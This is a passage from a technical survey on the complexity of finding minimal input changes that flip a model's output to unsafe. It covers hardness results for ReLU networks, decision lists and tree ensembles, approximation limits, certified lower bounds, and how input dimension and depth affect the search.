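Each set has a value that is 1 if at least one of its features is on and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of these values, so it counts the sets that contain a switched-on feature. With m sets, an output of m is unsafe.

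For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}, the network has six features and four ReLU units, and an output of 4 is unsafe.

| Features on | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | {4, 5} | {5, 6} | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

No single feature is a trigger, because each belongs to at most two of the four sets. Among the 15 pairs, only {2, 5} is a trigger. Only features 1, 2 and 3 can cover the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and only features 4, 5 and 6 can cover the other two. A triggering pair must therefore contain one feature from each group, and only 2 and 5 belong to both sets of their group.

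In any such network, the triggers that change k features correspond exactly to the hitting sets of size k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for finding small triggers in networks with one hidden layer would therefore give one for Hitting Set, and so for every problem in W[2]. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the lower bound for Clique also holds for Dominating Set, and therefore for finding small triggers in these networks. The connection weights are all 0 or −1, so the difficulty does not come from the weights either.

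If the tester switches off features 2 and 5 first, the switch-off procedure from the payment example finds the trigger in the last row of the table, which is twice as large as the smallest one. How close a fast algorithm can get to the smallest size is a question about approximation.

The example is an easy case because each set has only two members, which makes the problem the same as Vertex Cover. The doorman's method still works if no set has more than a members. It picks any set that contains none of the elements chosen so far, tries each of its members in turn, and stops each branch after k choices. This gives at most a^k branches. With k = 5, sets of three elements give at most 243 branches. Sets of 300 elements out of 1,000 give up to 2.43 trillion, which is not much better than checking all 8.25 trillion ways to choose five elements from 1,000. The worst cases are networks whose units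 each take input from a large share of the features.

### Depth and majority gates

The problem is already W[2]-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and it is W[P]-hard for networks of unlimited depth. Barceló and colleagues asked how the difficulty grows with the number of layers between these two cases. The ordinary W-hierarchy is built on AND, OR and NOT gates, which fit neural networks poorly because a network's units add up weighted inputs. They therefore used a related hierarchy whose circuits consist only of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

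Two ReLU units can do the work of one majority gate. If the gate has p inputs, s of them are on, and q is p/2 rounded down, then

max(0, s − q) − max(0, s − q − 1)

is 1 when s is greater than p/2 and 0 otherwise. For a gate with five inputs, q is 2. Two active inputs give 0 − 0 = 0, three give 1 − 0 = 1, and five give 3 − 2 = 1.

Level t of this hierarchy, W(Maj)[t], has the same limits on circuit depth and large gates as W[t]. Barceló and colleagues prove that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, counting the output layer, Minimum Change Required is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The result covers networks in which the number of digits in each weight is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of units.

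The hardness proof first rewrites an arbitrary circuit of level t, whose depth can be any constant, so that its depth is at most 3t + 3. It then replaces the gates with ReLU units layer by layer. The containment proof converts networks to circuits. It scales all weights up to whole numbers and replaces each ReLU unit with many simple switches. The first switch outputs 1 when the unit's sum reaches 1, the second when it reaches 2, and so on, so their outputs add up to the unit's value. The limit on the digits keeps the number of switches polynomial for any fixed number of layers. Turning the switches into majority gates and handling the starting input adds four levels, so 3t + 3 becomes 3t + 7.

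Together, the two halves of the result imply that the problem is strictly harder for 36 layers than for six if all levels of the hierarchy are distinct, which nobody has proved. The problem for six layers belongs to W(Maj)[10] (taking t = 1), and the problem for 36 layers is hard for W(Maj)[11] (taking t = 11). In general, under the same assumption, the problem is strictly harder for 9t + 27 layers than for 3t + 3, so the next pair is 45 and 9.

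The theorem does not distinguish six layers from seven, or from 35. Searching a six-layer network is still hard, because a single hidden layer is enough for W[2]-hardness, but this classification ranks it as easier than searching a 36-layer network. Trying all sets takes the same number of model runs at every depth. Barceló and colleagues describe the result as theoretical evidence for the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret.

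### Rules and decision lists

Ordyniak and colleagues ask which sizes, besides k, would make the search fast if kept small. They study human-readable models, such as decision trees, rule sets and ensembles. What they call a smallest local contrastive explanation is the same as a smallest trigger, because every feature in it has to flip. Any feature that kept its value could be left out.

Decision trees are easy, since they are free decision diagrams. Rules may look just as simple, but they are harder to search. A decision list is a sequence of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, give this answer; otherwise go on to the next rule", and ends with a default answer. The four sets from the hitting-set example make a list like this:

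- If features 1 and 2 are on, block.
- Otherwise, if features 2 and 3 are on, block.
- Otherwise, if features 4 and 5 are on, block.
- Otherwise, if features 5 and 6 are on, block.
- Otherwise, let through.

When every feature is on, the list blocks the request. To get the request through, someone has to switch off at least one feature in each rule, so the smallest trigger is again {2, 5}. Any instance of Hitting Set can be written as such a list. Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that finding small triggers in decision lists is W[2]-hard when k is the only parameter, a stronger result than the W[1]-hardness in the earlier version of their paper. The same holds for decision sets, in which all the rules give one answer and the default is the other.

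The search becomes fast if the rules are also short. Let a be the largest number of conditions in any rule. For each rule with the unsafe answer, the algorithm of Ordyniak and colleagues looks for the smallest change that makes this rule decide the outcome:

1. Flip every feature that has the wrong value for the chosen rule.
2. If no earlier rule applies now, stop. The chosen rule decides the outcome, and the flipped features are a trigger.
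3. If an earlier rule does apply, one of its conditions has to fail. Try each of its features in turn, except those that have already been flipped or that the chosen rule needs, and go back to step 2 after each flip.
4. Give up on a branch when it has more than k flips or no feature left to try.

In the list above, the unsafe answer is the default, which has no conditions, so step 1 flips nothing. With k = 2, the first rule applies, and the algorithm switches off feature 1 or feature 2. If it switches off 1, the second rule still applies, and the third rule still applies after flipping either {1, 2} or {1, 3}. If it switches off 2, the third rule applies, and the algorithm tries flipping 4 or 5 as well. The fourth rule still applies after flipping {2, 4}, but flipping {2, 5} reaches the unsafe default. The algorithm checks four pairs instead of 15. With k = 1, it would stop after checking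 two features, having proved that no single change works.

Each branch makes at most k flips, with at most a choices for each, so the running time is proportional to a^k times the square of the list's size. A list of 200 rules with three conditions each has size 800, so k = 5 gives about 156 million steps. An exhaustive search over 1,000 features would try trillions of sets and might have to read the whole list for each one.

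The algorithm is fast because it can read the list of rules. Each safe answer comes from a particular rule, and a trigger has to make one of that rule's few conditions fail. A tester who sees only the answers doesn't know what those conditions are.

Both k and the rule length have to be small for the problem to be tractable. With rules of three conditions but no limit on k, it is NP-hard, because a decision list can encode a 3-SAT formula. Each clause becomes a rule that gives the safe answer when all three of its literals are false, and the default answer is unsafe. An input gets the unsafe answer exactly when it satisfies the formula, so even deciding whether a trigger exists is NP-hard.

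The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules alone, however long the rules are and however large k is. Ordyniak and colleagues derive this from a general theorem about circuits with at most a fixed number of majority gates. The theorem gives a fixed-parameter algorithm whose parameter is the circuit's rank-width, which is small when the circuit can be cut repeatedly into parts with simple connections between them. For a decision list with r rules, their bound on the rank-width is 3 · 2^(3r), which is already 98,304 for five rules. Because the running time depends on the rank-width, the theorem does not provide a practical method.

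### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and returns the majority answer. A random forest, for example, is an ensemble of decision trees. A small trigger is easy to find for a single tree, but Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding one can be hard for an ensemble of trees.

One method merges the trees into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path through the merged tree passes through all the original trees, so its last leaf can be labelled with the majority answer. The backwards method then finds the smallest trigger. Three trees with 100 leaves each make a merged tree with up to a million leaves, which a computer can handle easily, but ten such trees make one with up to 10^20. For any fixed number of trees, the running time is polynomial, but the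 exponent grows with the number of trees.

If there are few trees and each is small, the ensemble reads only a few features, so trying every combination of them is enough. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem can still be solved efficiently when the trees are large, as long as there are few of them and each has only a few leaves for one of the two answers. For example, a tree with three leaves marked "let through" meets the condition on leaves even if it has thousands marked "block".

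The table collects their results for smallest triggers. "Rule length" means the largest number of conditions in a rule. An entry in the last column means the problem is hard even when all the sizes listed there are small.

| Model | Fast if these are small | Hard even if these are small |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast in every case | none |
| Decision set or list | k and rule length; or the number of rules | k alone; or rule length alone |
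| Ensemble of trees | number of trees, and leaves with the rarer answer in each tree | k and the number of trees; or k and the size of each tree |
| Ensemble of sets or lists | number of members, and rules in each; or k and rule length, if the number of members is fixed | k, number of members and rule length; or k, rules in each member and rule length |

The last row distinguishes between a fixed number of ensemble members and a small one. Ordyniak and colleagues extend the algorithm for decision lists to ensembles by trying every combination of rules that could decide the members' votes, one rule per member. An ensemble of g members with at most r rules each has up to r^g combinations, and the running time is r^g times a^k times the square of the ensemble's size. Three lists of 200 rules have 8 million combinations, and ten have about 10^23. The algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in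 k and a for any particular g, but not when g is itself a parameter, because g is in the exponent of r. A reduction from Clique shows that no other algorithm is likely to avoid this dependence on g.

An ensemble of many tiny models can be as hard to search as an ensemble of a few large ones. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the search is W[1]-hard in k even for ensembles of trees that test at most two features each, and for ensembles of decision sets that each have a single rule with at most two conditions. Each of these trees is easy to understand, and the difficulty comes entirely from the vote. When a single decision list gives a safe answer, the searcher can identify one rule that must stop matching the input. When a forest of 1,001 trees gives a safe answer, at least 501 trees voted for it, and the searcher knows only that some of those votes have to change. There may be a huge number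 of ways to choose which, and changing a feature to make one tree vote unsafe can switch another tree's vote back to safe.

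## Approximating the smallest trigger

A trigger slightly larger than the smallest one may be enough for a tester. If the smallest has five features, one with six or seven is nearly as informative and might take much less work to find.

For ReLU networks in general, finding a trigger is hard even if it need not be the smallest. Wurm's 3-SAT network has a trigger exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm that found a trigger whenever one existed, even one far larger than the smallest, would therefore solve 3-SAT. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio for these networks.

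The question is more interesting for monotone models, in which switching on more features never makes an unsafe output safe, so only the size of the smallest trigger is in doubt. The hitting-set network is monotone because a trigger only has to include at least one feature from each set.

### The greedy method

The greedy method starts with every feature off and repeatedly switches on the feature that meets the most unmet conditions. It is the standard method for Set Cover, which is equivalent to Hitting Set. In the Set Cover version, each feature covers the conditions it meets, and the aim is to cover every condition with as few features as possible.

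It fails to find the smallest trigger in the following case, which has 14 conditions. The last three columns show how many of the remaining conditions each feature would meet.

| Feature | Conditions it meets | At the start | After C | After C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 8–14 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1–4 and 8–11 | 8 | on | on |
| D | 5, 6, 12, 13 | 4 | 4 | on |
| E | 7, 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

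The greedy method takes C, D and E, although A and B are enough. The gap grows in larger versions of this example. If 19 features meet 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288 conditions, and two others each meet half of all the conditions, the greedy method takes the 19 features instead of the two.

The greedy method can't do much worse than that. Suppose that k features are enough to meet all m conditions. At every step, those k features meet all the remaining conditions, so at least one of them meets at least 1/k of the remainder. The greedy choice does at least as well. After t steps, at most m(1 − 1/k)^t conditions therefore remain, which is less than m·e^(−t/k). Once t reaches k ln m, this is less than one, so no conditions remain, and the greedy method needs at most k ln m features, rounded up. For k = 5, this is 35 features with a thousand conditions and 70 with a million.

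The switch-off procedure has no such guarantee. If one feature meets all 1,000 conditions and 1,000 other features each meet a different one, a tester who happens to start by switching off the feature that meets them all ends up with the other 1,000. The greedy method picks that one feature in its first step and is done.

However, the greedy method needs to know how many conditions each feature would meet. The hitting-set network outputs this count, so a tester can get it by running the model. If a model outputs only whether all the conditions hold, the tester has to work out the conditions from the weights.

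### The theorem for ReLU networks

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a much better guarantee than the greedy method. Dinur and Steurer proved that approximating Dominating Set within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0, as Karthik C. S., Laekhanukit and Manurangsi (2017) recount in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set*. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extended the limit for Set Cover to neural networks in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

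Their problem is to find the smallest change to an input x that turns the network's output from zero or negative to positive. They measure the change by the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the features. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this minimum within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. This rules out a factor of 0.99 ln n, for instance. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even 2^o(n^c) time is not enough, for some constant c between 0 and 1.

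The proof is simplest for yes/no features. Weng and colleagues use the units of the hitting-set network and add a final unit that computes

max(0, number of conditions met − n + 1),

which is 1 if all n conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Flipping a feature changes the input by exactly 1, so the total change equals the number of flipped features. An algorithm that approximates the smallest change would approximate the smallest set cover with the same ratio.

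Real-valued features need more care, because small changes can add up. Take three conditions with the features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Meeting all of them takes two whole features, but setting all three features to ½ also works in the hitting-set network, with a total change of only 1.5. Weng and colleagues prevent this by passing each of the d features u through two ReLU units that compute

−max(0, 1/d − u) + max(0, u − 1 + 1/d).

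The result is positive only if u is above 1 − 1/d. Each condition then takes the largest value among its features, and the output is the smallest value among the conditions. In the example with 14 conditions, d is 5, so a feature counts only if its value is above 0.8. Raising A and B to 0.81 gives an output of 0.01 with a total change of 1.62. If the smallest cover has s features, the smallest total change lies between (1 − 1/d)s and s, and these bounds are nearly equal when d is large.

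The theorem defines n as the number of neurons, but in the proof n is the number of conditions. For yes/no features, the two differ only by the final unit. For real-valued features, the network needs extra units to compute the largest and smallest values. If the instance comes from Dominating Set with n people, the network has roughly n² units, and ln(n²) = 2 ln n. The construction then rules out ratios up to about half the logarithm of the number of neurons, so the limit still grows with the size of the network, but more slowly than the theorem's wording implies.

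### Total change and number of features

Outside this construction, total change and the number of changed features can be very different. Changing ten features by 0.1 each gives the same total as changing one feature by 1.

A lower bound on the total change also gives a lower bound on the number of features changed. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, changing k features produces a total change of at most k, so a proof that the total must be at least 5.1 shows that at least six features must change. The same is not true of upper bounds, because an attack with a total change of 5 may alter hundreds of features slightly.

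The choice of measure can determine whether the exact problem is easy. A decision stump is a tree with a single test, and an ensemble of stumps adds their outputs to get a score, so each feature contributes to the score independently of the others. If a tester limits only the largest change to any one feature, the tester can handle each feature separately, and *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives an exact method that takes time proportional to T log T for T stumps. A limit on the number of changed features is also easy to handle because, as in a perceptron, the best k changes are the ones that individually lower the score most.

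*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) shows that limiting the total change makes the problem NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from Knapsack, the problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. A feature's weight is the distance it must move to cross its threshold, and its value is the resulting drop in the score. Suppose moving three features by 3, 2 and 2 lowers the score by 5, 3 and 3 respectively, and the total change can be at most 4. The first feature gives the largest drop, both overall and per unit of change, but moving the other two together lowers the score by 6.

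With larger trees, the effect of changing one feature can depend on the others. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that exact verification is then NP-hard, whether the limit is on the number of changed features or on the total change. This holds even for a restricted class of ensembles designed to be easier to verify.

### Approximation when k is small

Karthik and colleagues point out that a logarithmic ratio may be of little use when k is small. If the smallest trigger has five features, a guarantee of finding one with at most 70 is poor, and the guarantee gets worse as the number of conditions grows. They therefore study algorithms whose ratio F(k) depends only on k. Such an algorithm may take time f(k) times a polynomial and return a solution of size up to F(k) · k, where F can be any computable function, even 2^(2^k).

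They prove that no such algorithm exists for Dominating Set unless W[1] = FPT, where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. Stronger assumptions rule out longer running times, again for every F:

| Assumption | Running time ruled out |
|---|---|
| W[1] ≠ FPT | f(k) times a polynomial in n |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | f(k) · n^o(k) |
| k-SUM Hypothesis: finding k numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n^⌈k/2⌉ steps | n^(⌈k/2⌉ − ε) |
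| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis: no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^((1 − ε)n) for clauses of every length | n^(k − ε) |

Trying all sets of k people takes about n^(k+1) steps. Under the last assumption, accepting a far larger solution barely reduces that time in the worst case.

These limits also apply to networks with one hidden layer, because the triggers of a hitting-set network built from Dominating Set are exactly the dominating sets. Unless W[1] = FPT, no fixed-parameter algorithm can always distinguish such networks that have a trigger of k features from those whose smallest trigger has more than F(k) · k features.

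Lin and Zheng (2026) have since shown, in *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover*, that if W[1] ≠ FPT, no fixed-parameter algorithm for Set Cover achieves a ratio of o(log N / log log N), where N is the length of the input. This lower bound is close to the greedy guarantee, so allowing a running time of f(k) times a polynomial improves the worst-case ratio by little more than a factor of log log N, if at all.

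Approximating the smallest trigger of a deep network is harder than approximating Set Cover, because deep networks can encode any monotone circuit (one with AND and OR gates but no NOT gates). Finding the fewest inputs that make such a circuit output 1 is W[P]-complete. Eickmeyer, Grohe and Grüber, in *Approximation of Natural W[P]-complete Minimisation Problems is Hard*, proved that no fixed-parameter algorithm achieves an approximation ratio that is constant or a fixed power of log k unless FPT = W[P]. To prove this, they stack copies of a circuit in layers, and each layer widens the gap between circuits with a small trigger and those without one.

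Marx (2017), in *Completely inapproximable monotone and antimonotone parameterized problems*, extended this to every ratio that depends only on k, using a simpler construction. Suppose that an algorithm guarantees a ratio of 3, and the question is whether a circuit C has a trigger of at most two inputs. The proof builds a new circuit as follows:

1. Make a list of ways to colour the inputs with six colours, such that any six inputs get six different colours in at least one colouring.
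2. For each colouring and each pair of colours, make a copy of C that ignores all inputs of the other four colours.
3. Let the new circuit output 1 if, for every colouring, at least one copy outputs 1.

If two inputs make C output 1, they also make the new circuit output 1, because every colouring has a copy that keeps both. If C has no trigger of at most two inputs, no six inputs can make the new circuit output 1, because some colouring gives all six different colours and each of its copies keeps only two of them. So the smallest trigger of the new circuit has either at most two inputs or at least seven, and an approximation algorithm with a ratio of 3 could distinguish these cases. For a given k and ratio, the number of colourings grows in proportion to log n, so the construction is fast enough to turn the approximation algorithm into an exact one.

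The construction adds two layers of gates to the two that Hitting Set needs, so Marx's result already holds for circuits with four layers, unless FPT = W[2]. Marx expected that a result for Hitting Set itself would require much deeper techniques. Karthik and colleagues proved their result for the equivalent two-layer problem using communication complexity, the study of how much information several parties must exchange to compute something together. They assume W[1] ≠ FPT, which is a stronger assumption than the FPT ≠ W[P] that Marx needs for circuits of any depth.

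### Bounds from both sides

Without a guaranteed approximation ratio, a tester can still bound the size of the smallest trigger from both sides. If an attack finds a trigger of nine features, the smallest has at most nine. A relaxation gives a lower bound by replacing the problem with an easier one that allows more solutions, so the smallest solution of the easier problem can't be larger than the smallest real trigger. If that lower bound is four, the tester knows that a trigger of at most k features exists when k is 9 or more and doesn't exist when k is 3 or less, but the answer for k from 4 to 8 remains unknown.

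Set Cover can be relaxed to a linear program by allowing features to be partly on. The three conditions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} then need a total of at least 1.5, so a real trigger, whose features are either on or off, needs at least two. Sometimes there is a simpler proof. In the example with 14 conditions, only A and C meet condition 1, and only B and D meet condition 12. No feature meets both, so every trigger has at least two features. The greedy trigger has three, so it is at most 1.5 times the smallest possible size. The general guarantee for k = 2 and m = 14 would allow six features.

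Weng and colleagues show that guaranteeing a good lower bound is as hard as guaranteeing a good upper bound. If a lower bound is always within a factor α of the true minimum, multiplying it by α gives an upper bound that is also within a factor α of the minimum. Their theorem therefore limits fast verifiers as well as fast attacks.

"Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks" also presents two fast methods for computing provable lower bounds on the size of the smallest trigger. One, Fast-Lin, first computes a range for the weighted sum entering each ReLU unit. If the sum can be positive or negative, the method replaces the unit with two parallel lines, one above and one below its true output. For sums between −1 and 3, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 when the sum is 0, although the true output is 0. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

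The table compares the best certified lower bounds on total change with the smallest changes that an attack found, averaged over 100 images. The first three networks classify handwritten digits and the others classify small colour photographs.

| Layers × units per layer | Certified lower bound | Change found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1,024 | 5.10 | 17.26 | 3.4 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 2.92 | 17.80 | 6.1 |
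| 4 × 1,024 | 1.58 | 17.20 | 10.9 |
| 5 × 2,048 | 1.19 | 21.64 | 18.2 |
| 6 × 2,048 | 0.72 | 17.16 | 23.8 |
| 7 × 1,024 | 0.86 | 22.18 | 25.7 |

The true minimum could be anywhere between the lower bound and the size of the smallest change the attack found. The gap alone is not enough to tell whether the attack missed much smaller changes or the lower bound is too low.

### Do bad worst-case ratios mean bad answers in practice?

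Theorems that rule out an approximation ratio concern worst cases, as the exact hardness results do, and fast methods may do much better on trained networks. Weng and colleagues report that an attack came within 4% of the true minimum, measured by the largest change to any pixel, on a digit-recognition network with two layers of 20 units, where an exact solver could find that minimum. The certified lower bounds were less than half the true value, so most of the gap between the attack's result and the lower bound came from the lower bound. With three layers of 20 units, the attack was 19% above the minimum. The 3-SAT argument still rules out every guaranteed ratio for ReLU networks in general.

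This is weak evidence about large networks, because comparison with the exact answer is possible only when the problem is small enough to solve exactly. Weng and colleagues could run the exact solver only on digit-classification networks with fewer than 100 neurons.

A better guarantee is possible for networks in which no condition has more than *a* features. The simple approximation algorithm for Vertex Cover then applies. The tester picks any unmet condition, switches on all its features, and repeats until every condition is met. The resulting trigger is at most *a* times the size of the smallest one. With three features per condition, the ratio is at most 3, however many conditions there are.

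The results for small k are also asymptotic, so they may apply only at enormous sizes. Lin and Zheng's construction has a size ρ and can have up to ρ log n conditions. Their theorem requires ρ to be at least k raised to a power proportional to k². If the constant of proportionality were 1, the smallest permitted ρ for k = 5 would be 5^25, or about 3 × 10^17. A hitting-set network with that many conditions would need as many hidden units, so the theorem may not apply to five-feature triggers in networks of realistic size.

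## How depth, input dimension and input length affect the search

A small k does not make triggers easy to find in ReLU networks, but the input dimension, depth or input length may also be small. For example, a controller may read only ten sensors, a network may have a single hidden layer, or an attacker may be able to add only a few words to a text.

The input dimension d is the number of values that a model reads. If these are yes/no features, a small d makes every search easy because there are only 2^d inputs. With 20 features, a tester can run the model on all 1,048,576 inputs. A tester cannot try every input when the features are real numbers, such as sensor readings. Fixing all but a few chosen real-valued features of a larger input also produces a network with only those few inputs.

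### Counting linear regions

With two inputs, the points where a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive form a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. Three such lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, each with its own activation pattern, so at least one of the eight possible patterns has no region. With 100 units, a search has at most 5,051 first-layer regions to check, rather than about 1.3 × 10^30 patterns.

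With d inputs, each line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. For fixed d, the maximum number of regions that n hyperplanes can make grows in proportion to n^d. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units and d = 10 can have up to about 1.9 × 10^13 regions. Checking that many at a thousand linear programs per second would take about 600 years.

A second hidden layer can split each of these regions into about n^d pieces. Within a region, the first layer's outputs are linear functions of the input, so the second layer's units also switch along hyperplanes. A network with l layers, counting the output layer, has l − 1 hidden layers and so at most about n^((l−1)d) regions. In the example, a second layer of 100 units raises the bound from 10^20 to 10^40.

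Froese and colleagues turn this count into an algorithm:

1. Start with a single region that contains all inputs.
2. Go through the hidden layers in order. Cut every region along the hyperplanes where the units of the current layer switch, and discard pieces that have no interior. For each remaining piece, store its inequalities and the linear formula that holds there.
3. In each final region, solve one linear program per safety condition to see whether a permitted input violates it.

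The running time is n^((l−1)d) times a polynomial in the instance size. This is polynomial if d and l are both fixed, but the exponent grows with both. The method is fast for one input and one hidden layer, because 100 units cut a line into at most 101 intervals.

### Why a small input dimension is not enough

The older hardness proofs use one input per variable or vertex, so the input dimension d grows with the instance. They leave open whether an algorithm could run in time f(d) times a polynomial in the instance size. Assuming W[1] ≠ FPT, Froese and colleagues ruled this out for networks with one hidden layer in a 2026 ICLR paper.

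The proof starts from a coloured version of Clique. Each person in a group wears one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the group contains k people, one of each colour, who all know one another. The network has k inputs, one per colour, however many people there are. Each input is a number that identifies a person.

The people's numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of people. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 form such a set. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 wear red, persons 4 and 8 wear green, and persons 13 and 21 wear blue, and that the pairs who know each other are 1 and 8, 2 and 4, 1 and 13, 8 and 13, and 4 and 21. The red and green inputs then add up to 9 only for persons 1 and 8.

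For each person v, three ReLU units compute a narrow spike:

max(0, 8(x − v) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − v)) + max(0, 8(x − v) − 1).

This spike is 1 at x = v and falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛ from v. For each pair of people who know each other, three more units compute a spike of the same shape around the sum of their numbers, which falls to 0 at a distance of ¼. The output is the sum of all the spikes. The example has 33 units and three inputs.

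| Red, green, blue | Person spikes | Red + green | Red + blue | Green + blue | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 13 | 3 | 9: 1 | 14: 1 | 21: 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 21 | 3 | 6: 1 | 23: 0 | 25: 1 | 5 |
| 3, 8, 13 | 2 | 11: 0 | 16: 0 | 21: 1 | 3 |
| 1.05, 8, 13 | 2.6 | 9.05: 0.8 | 14.05: 0.8 | 21: 1 | 5.2 |

An output above 5 counts as unsafe. Each of the three colours and three pairs of colours contributes at most 1, so the output exceeds 5 only if all six contributions are positive. Every input must then lie within ⅛ of some person's number, and the sum of any two inputs must lie within ¼ of the sum for two people who know each other. The inputs therefore identify three people who all know one another, even when the inputs are not whole numbers, as in the last row.

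A fixed-parameter algorithm for small d would thus solve Clique for small k. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm runs in time f(d) · N^o(d), where N is the length of the instance. For a fixed number of layers, enumerating the regions is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

In an extended version from September 2026, Froese and colleagues show that the problem is W[l − 1]-hard in d for networks with l layers. Each of the k inputs again encodes a choice, here of one variable that is true in a logical formula. The first hidden layer turns these numbers into a yes/no value for each variable, and the later layers compute the ANDs and ORs of the formula. Each additional layer can compute one more level of the formula, which raises the level of the W-hierarchy by one. Searching for a few real numbers can thus be as hard as searching for a few features among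 thousands, because each number can encode the choice of one feature.

A tester might settle for a rough estimate of the highest possible unsafe score. Froese and colleagues show that no fixed-parameter algorithm in d can guarantee an estimate within any multiplicative factor, unless the W-hierarchy collapses at the relevant level. In the example, subtracting 5 from the output makes the maximum 1 if the three people exist and at most 0 if they don't. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million would show whether the maximum is positive. This depends on where the score has its zero point. Without the subtraction, the maximum is 6 if the three people exist and at most 5 if they don't, and this proof would rule out only fairly accurate estimates.

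The difficulty of the search also depends on the definition of "unsafe". If every non-zero output counts as unsafe and every real input is permitted, the search takes polynomial time for one hidden layer. Each unit bends the network's function along a hyperplane, and a program can check whether the bends along each hyperplane cancel out. With two hidden layers, the same search is W[1]-hard in d, because a ReLU unit placed after the output of the Clique network turns every negative output into zero.

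### One input and many layers

For a single real-valued input (d = 1), the bound on the number of regions is about n^(l−1), which is still large for deep networks. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in this case when the number of layers l is unlimited. With l as the parameter, it is W[t]-hard for every t, and no algorithm solves it in time f(l) · N^o(l) if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

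The proof packs all k choices into the digits of one number. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, the input 274 stands for variables 2, 7 and 4. To read the first digit, the network adds up nine steps, one for each multiple of 100 from 100 to 900. Each step takes two ReLU units:

max(0, 2(x − 100a) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − 100a)).

This is 1 if x is at least 100a, and 0 if x is at most 100a − ½. For x = 274, the steps for a = 1 and a = 2 are 1 and the others are 0, so the sum is 2, the hundreds digit. The next layer subtracts 200 and extracts the 7 from the remaining 74 in the same way. Once all the digits are separate, the rest of the network evaluates the formula.

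The digits can be split across several inputs. A network with d inputs needs about k/d layers to extract k choices, plus a fixed number of layers for the formula. More inputs can therefore make up for fewer layers, and vice versa, which is why the product of the two determines how much computation enumeration takes.

### Narrow networks and repeated steps

Limiting the number of units per layer does not make the search easy either. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when each layer has one unit, and the case of two units is open. When width and depth are both small, the network has few enough units that trying all activation patterns is feasible.

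A network's output can also become its next input, as in a control system that repeatedly adjusts a machine. The problem is then to decide whether some permitted starting point leads to an unsafe state within T steps. This is NP-complete if T is written in unary, where a million steps take a million symbols. Writing T in decimal shortens that to seven digits and makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every instance.

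Four numbers are enough to run any computer program. Bournez and colleagues store the program's memory in the base-4 digits of the numbers, using 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1. The unused digits leave gaps between the possible values, so a continuous function can read the leading digit. If the program ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3, one of the four numbers becomes positive and stays positive. This prevents meaningless starting points from counting as unsafe.

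This construction needs exact arithmetic. Reading a digit multiplies a number, and any error in it, by 4, so an error grows about a millionfold in ten steps. Bournez and colleagues expect the repeated problem to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, but have not proved it.

### Limited precision

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so each input has finitely many values. A 16-bit input has only 65,536, and a tester can try them all, whereas the one-input proof needs about 50 bits to encode five choices among 1,000 variables. In general, d inputs of b bits each have 2^(bd) combinations. The search is easy when b and d are both small, but ten 8-bit inputs have about 1.2 × 10^24 combinations. Low precision does not help when there are many inputs, because the problem is NP-complete even for yes/no features.

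*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) examines networks that round every calculation to a fixed number of bits. When linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs, reachability is NP-complete, as it is with exact arithmetic.

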